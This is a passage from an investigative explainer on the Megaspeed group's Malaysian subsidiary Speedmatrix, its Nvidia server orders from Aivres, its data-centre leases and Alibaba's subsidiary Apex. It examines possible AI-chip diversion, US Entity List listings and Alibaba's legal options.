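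By contrast, Malaysia's trade ministry says that Speedmatrix imports its own servers and AI chips and uses them at data centres it rents, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026). Megaspeed is known to have imported hardware through affiliates, but Liang does not name Swiftdata as one of the importers. Swiftdata could have signed contracts or guaranteed debts without appearing in customs data.

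BIS can list a company based on risk alone. If it had listed Megaspeed but not its parent, Swiftdata, Tan could have placed the next order in Swiftdata's name. The two companies shared a director, a secretary and a registered line of business, but a supplier that checked only names against the list would have missed the connection.

BIS also had to name Swiftdata to restrict it, because even the suspended affiliates rule would not extend Megaspeed's listing to its parent.

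Listing the parent will make more difference if that rule returns in January 2027. For example, if Swiftdata set up a wholly owned company to take over Megaspeed's customers, Swiftdata's entry would cover the new company under the rule, because Swiftdata would own more than half of it. Megaspeed's entry alone would not, because the new company would be Megaspeed's sister, not its subsidiary. While the rule remains suspended, BIS would have to find the new company and list it by name.

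Swiftdata's owners could still avoid this by setting up the new company themselves, without Swiftdata in the ownership chain. Neither entry would then cover it automatically. BIS would have to know who the owners are to recognise the new company as theirs, and it has not said whether it knows.

Unlike the sanctions the US Treasury uses to freeze property, an Entity List entry lets Swiftdata keep its Megaspeed shares, collect dividends on them or sell them. Megaspeed would stay on the list under a new owner because it has its own entry. Swiftdata has no reported trade in American goods, so its own entry may do it little immediate harm. Most of the damage would come through Megaspeed, its only reported asset.

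## Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary that bought and housed the servers

Speedmatrix Sdn. Bhd. is Megaspeed's operating company in Malaysia. It orders and imports Nvidia servers and runs them in data centres it rents from other companies. In 2024 and 2025, it recorded orders worth about US$2.5 billion with a single supplier.

*DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Megaspeed owns all of Speedmatrix. Other reports call Speedmatrix a subsidiary, a unit or an affiliate, and an affiliate could also have outside shareholders. An extract from Malaysia's company register would be better evidence than any of these reports. If Faisal is right, whether suppliers needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Speedmatrix depends, through Megaspeed, on Swiftdata, whose owners nobody has publicly identified.

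A photograph in Tan Ai Leng (2026), *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed*, shows Speedmatrix's office in Iskandar Puteri, a planned city in the state of Johor. Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore and has become one of the region's main sites for data centres, partly because Singapore is short of land and power. Megaspeed's staff could visit the machines on a day trip from Singapore.

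### MITI's account of the company

Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, described Speedmatrix on 13 November 2026 as a tenant at Malaysian data centres that brings in its own servers and AI chips. The landlord in such an arrangement may not know who is using the servers remotely. The tenant can also take them away when it leaves, so it is important to know where Speedmatrix's servers went after a lease ended.

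Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips, so MITI never had to approve Speedmatrix's imports, and the government's main record of them is probably the company's customs declarations. Since July 2025, however, companies have needed a MITI permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export, re-export, tranship or transit high-performance American AI chips from or through Malaysia.

That date limits what Malaysia could prosecute. If Speedmatrix had sent servers out of the country in 2024, it would not have needed this permit, but it might still have broken American law. Lying to customs about the goods would have been a separate offence under Malaysia's Customs Act 1967. MITI is checking with customs officers whether any re-exports took place.

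The ministry issued its statement after Megaspeed cited a MITI review as evidence of its own innocence. MITI did not deny that its officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but it said the visits were part of its regular monitoring of the industry and had not cleared anyone. "Any suggestion otherwise is inaccurate," the ministry said in the statement, reported by AsiaOne.

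MITI also reminded companies not to misrepresent their dealings with government agencies, which reads like a rebuke to Megaspeed. The ministry repeated that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but said companies operating there should take them into account when doing business abroad.

### The orders from Aivres

The Reuters records are the best evidence of what Speedmatrix bought. *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carries Reuters' summary of the largest entries, attributes several large equipment orders to Speedmatrix. The supplier was Aivres Systems, a server maker in California.

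The table lists those orders, with unit prices calculated from the totals. The last column is an estimate that assumes eight processors in each H100 or H200 server and 72 in each GB300 system.

| Order | Quantity | Value | Date | Price per unit | Estimated processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 systems | 249 | US$804 million | July 2025 | US$3.23 million | 17,928 |
| Components for those systems | Not given | US$136 million | Not given | – | – |
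| H100 servers | 2,362 | US$578 million | Not given | US$245,000 | 18,896 |
| H200 servers | 2,248 | US$547 million | Not given | US$243,000 | 17,984 |
| H100 servers | 1,088 | US$265 million | Not given | US$244,000 | 8,704 |
| H200 servers | 818, raised from 816 | About US$199 million | Not given | US$243,000 | 6,544 |

The orders total about US$2.53 billion and, on those assumptions, roughly 70,000 processors. Speedmatrix's two H100 orders alone would have supplied more than 27,000, compared with the about 16,000 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest language model of 2024.

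The assumptions are reasonable but could be wrong. The Straits Times calls the GB300 units "computing modules", which might mean something smaller than a full rack, but at more than US$3 million each they were almost certainly racks. The usual GB300 rack holds 72 processors. Including the US$136 million of extra components, each unit cost about US$3.8 million. If each server holds eight processors, the servers cost about US$30,000 per processor, which is a normal price for those chips. The HGX H100 that MegaSpeed's website advertises also normally holds eight.

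The H200 servers cost no more than the H100 ones, which is a little odd because the H200 is newer and has much more memory. Speedmatrix may have ordered the H100s earlier, when they were scarcer. The two kinds of server may also have come with different networking equipment or warranties.

The orders don't establish how much equipment Speedmatrix has, because Reuters could not confirm which transactions went through, and some entries amend earlier ones, so adding them together could count the same machines twice. Reuters also could not establish who ultimately used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the export licences that some of the deals may have needed. Its total of US$13.3 billion for all 110 entries is an even poorer guide to hardware because it includes deposits and loans.

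EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has bought more than 136,000 processors since 2023. If every Aivres order went through, Aivres supplied about half of them and Megaspeed must have had other large suppliers.

Megaspeed itself, the Singapore company, signed a US$42 million supplement for 166 H800 units, or about US$253,000 each. Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 US export limits. The United States restricted the H800 too in October 2023. A company in Singapore had no obvious technical reason to choose it over an H100. Megaspeed may have bought stock that a seller could no longer send to China, although the price doesn't suggest a bargain.

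### Dealings between Speedmatrix and its parent

The records also include about US$300 million of cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The Straits Times does not report which company paid the other. Speedmatrix probably ran the machines and charged Megaspeed for computing time, which Megaspeed then sold to customers. If so, an investigator would need both companies' files to match a server with the person using it.

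Another internal agreement covered 200 H200 servers for US$44 million. At US$220,000 each, the price was about a tenth less than Speedmatrix agreed to pay Aivres. If one Megaspeed company was selling servers to another, the same machines could appear in both companies' purchase records and be counted twice. The inventory that Megaspeed promised in November would therefore need serial numbers to be convincing.

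### Aivres and its link to Inspur

Aivres used to be called Inspur Systems. It was the American arm of Inspur, the world's third-largest server maker when the United States blacklisted it in March 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US government blacklists China’s largest server maker Inspur*.

Asia Times traces the name change through the filings of Inspur Electronic Information Industry, the Inspur company that owned the American business. An earlier filing had used the name Inspur Systems, but the company's interim report of August 2023, five months after the listing, referred to a wholly owned US distribution unit called Aivres Systems. The company's 2023 annual report, published in April 2024, no longer mentioned Aivres or any American operations.

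Inspur may have sold Aivres by then or only stopped mentioning it. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Aivres still had ownership ties to Inspur, but did not give the size of any stake. So the evidence that Inspur owned all of Aivres in 2023 is better than the evidence about who owned it when Speedmatrix placed its orders.

In March 2025 the Commerce Department added six Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List for helping to develop supercomputers for China's military. Five were in China and one in Taiwan, according to Fidelity's *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. Aivres was not among them, and its being a Californian company made a listing very unlikely.

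Inspur's listing restricts what others may supply to Inspur. An American company could sell chips to Aivres inside the United States without exporting anything. Aivres could then generally ship the finished servers to a Singaporean-owned company in Malaysia without a licence, at least until the 19 November rule. The sale would have needed a licence if Inspur itself had been a buyer, consignee or end user, or if Speedmatrix's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Buying from Aivres was therefore not an offence in itself, and it does not show that Inspur received any of the servers.

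The trade is harder to defend politically because a company with ties to a blacklisted Chinese manufacturer was supplying some of Nvidia's best processors to a company that rented computing power to Chinese customers. Even if every shipment was legal, the arrangement undermined much of the purpose of the export controls.

Speedmatrix was probably not Aivres's only large customer in the region. The New York Times found that Aivres had exported more than US$3 billion of servers with Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips, according to Eastern Mirror's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America’s latest AI chip tech*. Speedmatrix's order for the GB300, a Blackwell product, came to less than a third of that amount, including components. Eastern Mirror also reports that the servers went first to South-East Asia and were then diverted to China. The Reuters records show no hardware reaching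 China.

### An order placed after Nvidia's ban

Speedmatrix placed its GB300 order in July 2025, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. This order is the largest of the orders and the only one for which The Straits Times gives a date.

Nvidia may still have kept to its own ban while Aivres kept taking Megaspeed's orders. Aivres might not have known about the ban, or might have thought it did not apply to a Malaysian subsidiary with a different name. The July date also comes from an entry in Megaspeed's internal records, and the two companies could have agreed on most of the deal earlier. Even so, a ban on direct sales does little if the customer can buy from a server maker instead.

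Bloomberg found that at least 17,544 GB300 chips were imported in November 2025, at roughly US$44,850 each. If each system holds 72 chips, Speedmatrix ordered 17,928 at the same price. The imports may have been most of this order, arriving four months later. But another supplier could have charged the same, so the match does not establish that Aivres delivered anything. A purchase order and a shipping document with the same serial numbers would establish that it did.

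Nvidia told Reuters that it was still vetting Aivres and had no plans to supply it, AsiaOne reports. Neither Aivres nor Inspur responded to Reuters. Nvidia's answer does not explain how Aivres obtained enough Nvidia processors to offer Speedmatrix tens of thousands of them, or whether Nvidia had sold to Aivres before. Companies normally vet customers before supplying them, and by December 2026 Aivres had been selling servers under its new name for three years.

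### Where the machines were to stand

If Aivres delivered everything in the table, Speedmatrix would need about 100 megawatts to run the hardware, before cooling. An eight-processor H100 or H200 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, and a GB300 rack draws roughly 140, so the servers would need about 66 megawatts and the racks another 35.

The Reuters records include several data-centre deals in Malaysia. The Straits Times does not specify which Megaspeed company was to be the tenant in each, but MITI's description of Speedmatrix suggests it was the tenant in at least some.

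| Landlord | Capacity | Value | Status in the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTL DC South | 96 megawatts | US$897 million | Agreement, May 2025 |
| Computility Technology | 100 megawatts | US$781 million | Proposal, August 2025 |
| Bridge Data Centres | Not given | US$122 million | Lease |
| GDS | Not given | US$66 million | Lease |
| Brightray Science | Not given | US$53 million | Lease |

The largest deal, with YTL DC South, part of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, was for 96 megawatts and cost US$897 million over seven years. That is about US$128 million a year, or about US$1.33 million per megawatt a year (US$111 per kilowatt a month). The Straits Times does not report whether the price includes electricity, which would greatly affect how expensive the deal was.

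Seven years' rent would be about two-fifths of the cost of filling the site with GB300 racks. If all 96 megawatts went to these racks, the site could hold nearly 700, which would cost about US$2.2 billion at the price Speedmatrix agreed with Aivres. Speedmatrix had ordered only 249, so Megaspeed must have planned to buy far more hardware, move existing servers there or leave much of the site empty for a time.

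YTL DC South required a bank guarantee (a bank's promise to pay if the tenant does not) of US$300 million, more than two years' rent. Megaspeed's liabilities roughly equalled its assets at the end of 2024, so a bank would probably have wanted cash or other security before issuing it. Customer deposits, the largest known of which came from Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, could have provided that security, but there is no evidence that they did.

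Megaspeed was still planning to expand while under investigation. It recorded the YTL agreement in the same month US investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. The Computility proposal came two months after American agents visited Megaspeed and Nvidia stopped selling to it. Computility was to deliver its 100 megawatts in two phases during 2026. Megaspeed's managers evidently expected to get more chips from somewhere, or thought the ban would not last.

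At YTL's rate, the US$122 million lease in the records would cover only about sixteen months' use of the 68.4 megawatts that Bridge Data Centres had set aside for Megaspeed. The lease may therefore be for just part of that space, or Bridge may have charged much less than YTL.

### Bridge and DayOne withdraw

Bridge's site was Megaspeed's largest by far, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). In autumn 2025, Nvidia saw a vast number of servers there. By February 2026, Bridge had given Megaspeed's capacity there to Zenlayer, a cloud company in Los Angeles. Bridge told the banks behind a US$2.8 billion loan about the change in a letter, but gave no reason.

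It is unclear what happened to the servers. Megaspeed could have moved them to another landlord's site or put them in storage. Zenlayer might have taken over some of them along with the space. They could also have left Malaysia, although by then an exporter would have needed a MITI permit. The servers in the H100 and H200 orders would have drawn about as much power as the whole Bridge site could supply, so a large part of Speedmatrix's hardware may have had to move. Nvidia's sighting of the servers in 2025 is therefore much weaker evidence of where they are now.

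Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites in South-East Asia several times in 2025 and promised in December to check them again "in the near future". In April 2026 it declined to comment on whether it had visited the Bridge site in recent months or knew about the change of tenant. Bain Capital, Bridge and Zenlayer also declined to comment, and Megaspeed did not respond.

DayOne, a data-centre company in Singapore, became the second landlord known to have cut ties with the group. Bloomberg's *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (2026), published on 3 December, reported that DayOne was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts of capacity from DayOne in Malaysia. DayOne did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and Reuters said in *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip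 curbs* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report.

DayOne began contacting its lenders on 24 November, the day after BIS filed the rule for the US listing, and told banks that it would formally end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, according to ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Malaysia also announced its own notice against hosting the seven companies on 24 November, so DayOne would soon have come under pressure to drop Speedmatrix anyway.

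DayOne also had a commercial reason to give up Speedmatrix. It had put plans for a multibillion-dollar US share offering on hold, and it would have to remove every link to Megaspeed to win investors back. The loss would be small, because Speedmatrix's 18 megawatts made up less than 1 per cent of the roughly 2.3 gigawatts that Faisal reports DayOne had under contract.

The DayOne contract may be the GDS lease in the Reuters records. DayOne was once the international affiliate of the Chinese operator GDS Holdings and was called GDS International until 2025. At YTL's rate, US$66 million would pay for 18 megawatts for just under three years, which is plausible for a data-centre lease. But DayOne's contracts could also be separate from the GDS lease.

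Banks seem to have had considerable influence over both landlords. Data-centre companies borrow heavily to build, and they have to persuade lenders that their tenants will keep paying. After Bridge removed Megaspeed, American banks that had lent to its Malaysian site tightened their loan documents to protect themselves against possible breaches of US law. A landlord that kept Speedmatrix as a tenant might find it harder to borrow, even if renting it space was legal.

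If DayOne keeps to its timetable, Speedmatrix will have to leave by about late February 2027. Investigators who want to count its servers at DayOne would do better to go before then, while the machines should still be in their racks.

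## Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba subsidiary

Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) belongs to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group, not to Megaspeed. It rented computing power from Megaspeed, paid for much of it in advance, and has a claim on Speedmatrix's assets if the deal fails.

Apex was set up in July 2023. Cheong and Liang report that its registered address is Lazada One on Bras Basah Road, which Alibaba leases with Lazada, its online shopping business in South-East Asia. Culper Research (2026), an American investment firm that was betting against Nvidia's shares, reports that Singapore filings give Apex's only purpose as "providing procurement activities".

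No outlet appears to have reported that Alibaba owns any part of Megaspeed. An investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, reproduced in China Digital Times' *【404文库】财新｜康伟与黄乐的算力帝国崩塌 鸠占鹊巢后前景几何* (2026), names Tan Yong Pong as Swiftdata's director and only shareholder. People who know the company told the magazine that Tan only signed documents and that a Chinese financier, Kang Wei, ran the business. If they are right, the registered owner did not control Megaspeed, but nothing they said suggests that Alibaba did.

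Apex had a good reason to rent advanced chips rather than buy them. Its parent, Alibaba, is headquartered in Hangzhou, China, so under the 2023 rules a supplier needed a licence to sell Apex the chips even in Singapore. Megaspeed's parent was Singaporean, at least on paper, so Megaspeed could generally buy them without a licence.

Megaspeed planned its business around customers like Alibaba. In company documents described by Caixin, a Chinese cloud company would first settle the specifications, price and quantity of the chips with Nvidia, then sign a lease with Megaspeed that guaranteed a minimum payment. Megaspeed would buy the chips from Nvidia, install them in a data centre and keep them running. If the Apex deal followed this plan, Alibaba chose the hardware and Nvidia knew whom it was for. But the plan alone doesn't show that the deal was done this way, and Speedmatrix's largest known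 orders went to Aivres rather than Nvidia.

### The 2024 agreements and the pledge

Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly US$474 million in advance on 18 June, according to Singapore company records that Bloomberg found and Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the payment worked as a deposit. Neoclouds commonly ask for deposits because they don't order chips until a customer has committed to paying for them.

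In the customs data Bloomberg used, Megaspeed's first Nvidia shipments appear less than a week after Apex paid. That is hardly enough time to order, build and ship servers, so probably either Megaspeed had ordered them earlier and needed Apex's money to take delivery, or a supplier had some in stock.

Speedmatrix gave Apex security over its assets under an agreement that also dates from 18 June 2024. Reports differ on what it pledged:

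- Cheong and Liang, who worked from company records, describe specified IT and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights.
- The Financial Times, which AsiaOne cites, reported that Speedmatrix pledged its entire business, and Culper describes the pledge the same way.
- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed offered its shares in Speedmatrix.

These accounts may all be correct. A creditor often takes security over both a company's assets and its shares, in separate documents. Speedmatrix would have registered its asset pledge in Malaysia. Megaspeed, as the shareholder, would have registered its share pledge in Singapore, where Bloomberg's records come from.

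Speedmatrix keeps the pledged equipment as long as it meets its obligations. If it defaulted, for example by failing to provide the computing power, Apex could normally appoint a receiver to take charge of the equipment and sell it. Apex would then be paid from the proceeds ahead of ordinary creditors, such as a landlord owed rent. A pledge of shares is more powerful, because whoever takes the shares gets the whole company, including its leases and customers. The security shows that Apex had a lot of money at risk, but not that it ran the data centres.

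It is hard to tell how well the security protects Apex. AsiaOne reports that Speedmatrix had assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit (roughly US$2 billion) at the end of 2024, and that it does not disclose in its filings how much of the debt the security covers. Servers also lose value quickly as Nvidia releases faster ones.

Malaysian records still showed the arrangement as active on 11 November 2026. Apex still has a strong claim to the servers, but the listing twelve days later made the security much harder to use. A receiver would need a licence to hand the servers to Apex, now a listed company, and BIS would presumably refuse it. Selling them to somebody else in Malaysia would also need a licence under the 19 November rule, at least for the advanced chips, so Apex may struggle to find a buyer.

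### What Apex paid and ordered

Apex was Megaspeed's core customer, according to the Caixin article in China Digital Times, and in 2024 it paid more than US$2 billion in advance for about 5,000 servers. That is over US$400,000 per server, compared with the roughly US$244,000 that Speedmatrix was agreeing to pay Aivres at the time. The difference may have paid for networking equipment and data-centre space, or the advance may also have covered later orders.

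A person familiar with the matter gave Reuters a larger total, saying Apex had prepaid "Megaspeed and other companies" about US$4.2 billion for computing capacity in South-East Asia. Megaspeed's share of that is unknown. The total is supported by Apex's accounts, which Culper reports showed more than US$4.1 billion in prepayments and US$4.2 billion in loans owed to Alibaba on 31 March 2025.

The Reuters records contain many entries for Apex. The table shows the main ones that The Straits Times published, except for an Indonesian project. The last column is calculated from the published totals.

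| Entry | Value | What it covers | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit, March 2025 | US$2.12 billion | 615 systems | US$3.45 million |
| Refundable deposit, March 2025 | US$1.52 billion | 440 Blackwell systems | US$3.45 million |
| Supplementary agreement | US$1.1 billion | 44,820 petaflops, due by 28 February 2026 | – |
| Agreement | US$445 million | 2,248 computing modules | US$198,000 |
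| Additional deposits | US$110 million | Not given | – |
| Deposit refund | US$50 million | Not given | – |
| Monthly service agreements, late 2024 | US$14–16 million each | Not given | – |

As with Speedmatrix's orders, these amounts should not be added together, because one is money going back to Apex and both March entries change an existing agreement that runs until March 2028. Reuters describes the US$1.52 billion as a deposit in the article carried by The Straits Times and as an order in the one carried by AsiaOne.

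Apex's accounts are another reason for caution, because they show only US$4.1 billion in prepayments to all suppliers. If Apex had paid both March deposits in full by the end of that month, on top of the US$2 billion or more that Caixin reports for 2024, the total would have exceeded US$5.6 billion. Apex must have paid some of the money later, counted earlier deposits towards the new ones, or never paid all of it.

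A former Megaspeed employee told Caixin that large sums would arrive in the company's account, stay briefly and then move to various other accounts. The employee said staff signed some contracts afterwards to give these transfers a genuine commercial background. If so, the records may list a payment accurately but misstate its purpose. These claims come from one unnamed person, who did not link them to Apex specifically.

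The monthly agreements look more like ordinary rent. One agreement, for about US$15 million a month from July to December 2024, would have brought in about US$90 million, less than a third of Megaspeed's 2024 revenue of US$294 million. Apex probably had other agreements running at the same time, or Megaspeed had other large customers.

### How Apex's orders match Speedmatrix's purchases

Apex ordered computing power in petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Several of its orders match what Speedmatrix bought when converted back into numbers of machines.

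The simplest case is the supplementary agreement for 44,820 petaflops, which was very probably for the computing power of the 249 GB300 systems that Speedmatrix ordered from Aivres in July 2025. Dividing 44,820 by 249 gives exactly 180, the speed in petaflops of one 72-processor GB300 rack in 16-bit arithmetic, a standard measure for AI training. (Nvidia advertises twice that speed, but its figure relies on skipping part of the calculation, which many users can't do.)

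The same test can be applied to eight more batches in Caixin's documents, all of which Apex had ordered by mid-2025. An eight-processor H100 or H200 server has a 16-bit speed of 7.912 petaflops. The third column of the table shows each batch's speed divided by 7.912 for the first six batches and by 180 for the last two.

| Apex batch | Petaflops | Machines this implies | Match in the Reuters records |
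|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 13,355.456 | 1,688 servers | None published |
| Third | 8,608.256 | 1,088 servers | Speedmatrix order for 1,088 H100 servers |
| Fourth | 18,688.144 | 2,362 servers | Speedmatrix order for 2,362 H100 servers |
| Fifth | 11,361.632 | 1,436 servers | None published |
| Sixth | 6,456.192 | 816 servers | Speedmatrix order for 816 H200 servers, later 818 |
| Seventh | 17,786.176 | 2,248 servers | Speedmatrix order for 2,248 H200 servers; Apex agreement for 2,248 modules |
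| Eighth | 79,200 | 440 racks | Apex deposit for 440 systems |
| Ninth | 110,700 | 615 racks | Apex deposit for 615 systems |

Dividing each of the six server batches' figures by 7.912 gives a whole number. A random figure with three decimal places would do so only about once in 8,000 times, so the batches almost certainly consist of eight-processor machines. Four of the resulting machine counts match Speedmatrix's orders exactly, which is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence.

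Speedmatrix most likely bought servers one batch at a time to fill Apex's orders, much as Megaspeed's business plan described. This is an inference from published figures, since neither Reuters nor Caixin reports a contract that assigns a particular Aivres order to Apex. Another Megaspeed company may have bought the 1,688 and 1,436 servers that have no match, or Reuters may have left those orders out of its summary.

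The two sets of matching figures are not fully independent, because both come largely from documents of Megaspeed and its business partners. If staff wrote some contracts after the fact, they could have made the quantities agree. Import data are a better check on whether the machines arrived. Culper found trade records showing that Speedmatrix imported US$4.6 billion of goods between December 2024 and January 2026, of which US$4.0 billion came from Aivres. That is well above the US$2.5 billion of Aivres orders that Reuters published, so Aivres probably delivered most of those orders and others too.

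The six server batches total 9,638 servers, or about 77,000 processors. Apex's last two batches were for 1,055 racks, which would hold about 76,000 processors of a much faster generation. The racks were due at the end of 2025 and early in 2026, when Megaspeed was already under investigation in two countries. Speedmatrix's only published order for such racks was for 249. These 249 may have been a first instalment of the 1,055, or the supplementary agreement may have added them to the total.

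None of this shows who used the machines. Apex may have bought the computing power for Alibaba's own AI developers, its cloud customers, or both.

### The short-seller's allegation

Culper alleged in its report on Nvidia, published on 13 May 2026, that Alibaba had "secretly financed" Megaspeed through what appeared to be shell companies, and that China still accounted for over 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from computing products in its 2026 financial year. Nvidia had maintained that its Chinese business fell to zero after new US restrictions in April 2025.

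Culper is a short-seller, which means it borrows shares, sells them, and profits if it can buy them back at a lower price. It therefore stood to gain if its report frightened other investors into selling Nvidia shares. In its terms of use, Culper warns readers to assume that it has a position in any company it covers and may trade immediately after publishing.

Its argument about Alibaba is based on company accounts. Alibaba lent Apex US$4.2 billion, and Apex recorded nearly all of it as prepayments. Megaspeed's accounts for the end of 2024 show US$2.9 billion in "refundable deposits received" from an unnamed source. They also show US$2.9 billion due from Megaspeed's subsidiaries, such as Speedmatrix, which suggests that Megaspeed passed the deposits on to them. Speedmatrix then bought servers from Aivres.

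Later reporting supports most of these steps. Reuters' source confirmed the prepayments, and The Straits Times found the pledge in company records. Caixin's figure implies that Apex supplied at least two-thirds of Megaspeed's deposits at the end of 2024, assuming Megaspeed had not repaid much by then. The deposits also explain how Megaspeed acquired about US$3 billion of assets while spending less than a million dollars of cash on investment. It could lend its customers' money to its subsidiaries, which bought the assets.

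The size of the deposits is the best evidence that Alibaba paid for the hardware. In March 2025 Apex's deposits were set at about US$3.45 million per system. Four months later Speedmatrix agreed to pay Aivres US$3.23 million for each GB300 system, or about US$3.8 million with the extra components. If Apex paid in full, its deposit would have covered roughly nine-tenths of the US$3.8 million. Megaspeed's shareholders had put in about US$10 million by the end of 2023, so Alibaba would have carried far more of the risk than they did.

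The supplementary agreement fits the same pattern. Its value was US$1.1 billion, US$160 million more than the recorded cost of the 249 systems and their components. That difference would have had to cover space, electricity, staff and any profit.

Whether this was financing or renting depends partly on how those terms are defined. The person close to Alibaba called the payment a deposit, and the records describe it as refundable. But a customer that pays in advance for nearly all of a supplier's equipment, and takes security over it, is in much the same position as a bank that lent the money. Apex was not in the position of an owner, because Speedmatrix would have kept any gain in the servers' value.

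Culper's claim of secrecy is less convincing. Apex's filings name Alibaba as its parent, its office is in a building that Alibaba leases, and the pledge was on a public register. Alibaba did not advertise the arrangement, but anyone who paid for the documents could have found the connection, as Culper did.

Culper noted that Nvidia's assurance about Megaspeed's shareholders could be accurate even if Alibaba's money paid for the chips. It also reported that the Chinese state still owns a third of Aivres, which Reuters did not include in its account of Aivres's ties to Inspur.

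Other parts of the report rely on sources Culper did not name. *Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* (Hong, 2026) repeats a claim from one of them, a Megaspeed employee, that Jensen Huang visited data centres linked to Megaspeed every few months and always brought Alibaba representatives. Nobody has publicly confirmed this claim. If it is true, Nvidia would find it hard to maintain that it did not know whose computing power Megaspeed was selling.

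Christian Lamarco, who runs Culper's research, has published dozens of reports since 2019. Institutional Investor's *Does Culper Research’s Christian Lamarco Have a Penchant for International Intrigue?* describes earlier reports that invoked the Chinese Communist Party, money laundering and a Mexican drug cartel. His preference for dramatic stories is a reason to check his documents, but other reporters have already checked several of the ones in this case.

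Nvidia's share price is a poor test of whether he was right. Investors largely ignored the report at first, according to The New York Times' *This trader raised alarm about Nvidia’s China entanglements months ago* (2026), and the share price doesn't tell us much about where Megaspeed's money came from.

### Alibaba's reply

On 24 November 2026, Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous, saying that Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions". It promised to use all legal avenues to protect its rights and reputation. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that Apex may be the first Alibaba company the United States has put on the Entity List.

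The reply denies diversion but not the payments, the pledge or the renting of computing power. It also doesn't fully answer BIS, which cited a risk of involvement in diversion, because a company can be involved in someone else's diversion by paying for the chips. Apex rented its computing power, so it may never have had any chips of its own to divert. In that case, the reply could be true even if someone at Megaspeed had moved servers to China.

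BIS has published nothing to show that Apex knew of any diversion. The public evidence shows that Apex was a very large customer with a strong financial interest in where the servers were. A creditor with security over servers in Malaysia would normally want them to stay where a receiver could find them, but it is also possible that Apex wanted them moved.

Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked about the internal records in December.

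### Whether Alibaba could win in court

No lawsuit over Apex's listing appears to have become public by early December 2026. If Alibaba sues, it will have few grounds under American law to challenge the listing.

A company can usually challenge a US government decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a judge can overturn the decision if it is arbitrary or the agency has too little evidence for it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's export control decisions from this review, so Alibaba couldn't win simply by showing that BIS's evidence against Apex was weak.

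The leading case is *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). BIS had listed Changji Esquel, a yarn maker in Xinjiang, China, in 2020 over alleged forced labour. The company argued that Congress had not authorised BIS to list companies for human rights abuses. It asked for the listing to be suspended while the case continued, but the federal appeals court in Washington refused. Because the company could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, it had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the law, and the court thought it was unlikely to do so.

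Apex would have a harder case than Changji Esquel, which could at least argue that export controls were not meant to address labour abuses. Preventing the diversion of advanced chips is close to the main purpose of export controls, so Apex would struggle to find a prohibition that BIS had violated.

Alibaba could also argue that BIS violated the US Constitution by listing Apex without first giving it notice or a chance to respond. US courts have generally rejected such due-process claims from foreign organisations that have no property or presence in the United States. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, but Apex is a separate company in Singapore and would probably have to show its own connection to the United States.

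Alibaba is already suing the US government over a different list. On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon named it a Chinese military company, which bars it from US defence contracts. Alibaba sued in federal court in California later that month, arguing that the designation had "no basis in fact or law" (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*).

The case against the Pentagon has better prospects because judges can review the Pentagon's evidence. In 2021 a judge suspended the designation of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi under an earlier version of the Pentagon's list, though another upheld the drone maker DJI's designation in 2025. Winning would not remove Apex from the Entity List, which has a different legal basis. Apex would still have to persuade the End-User Review Committee, where the Pentagon could block its removal.

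## MSFusion, the Malaysian company that denies being owned by Megaspeed

Megaspeed listed MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 MSFusion's only shareholder was WFCT Cayman Holdings Ltd. Faisal takes both facts from corporate filings reviewed by The Edge, a Malaysian business newspaper. So MSFusion's denial of any equity link with Megaspeed could be true now, even though Megaspeed used to own it.

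Press reports on the listing don't give MSFusion's date of incorporation, directors or line of business. A reporter could probably get all three from Malaysia's company register, which sells company profiles to the public for a small fee. The "MS" in the name may stand for Megaspeed, though those are common initials.

BIS gives four addresses for MSFusion, more than for any other company in the rule. Three are in the state of Johor, in Johor Bahru, Iskandar Puteri and Kota Tinggi, and the fourth is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. Kota Tinggi is a largely rural district and an odd place for a technology company's office. BIS doesn't specify what any of the addresses is for. The one in Kota Tinggi could be a director's home, a warehouse or a data centre, and a data centre would matter most to investigators.

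### The denial

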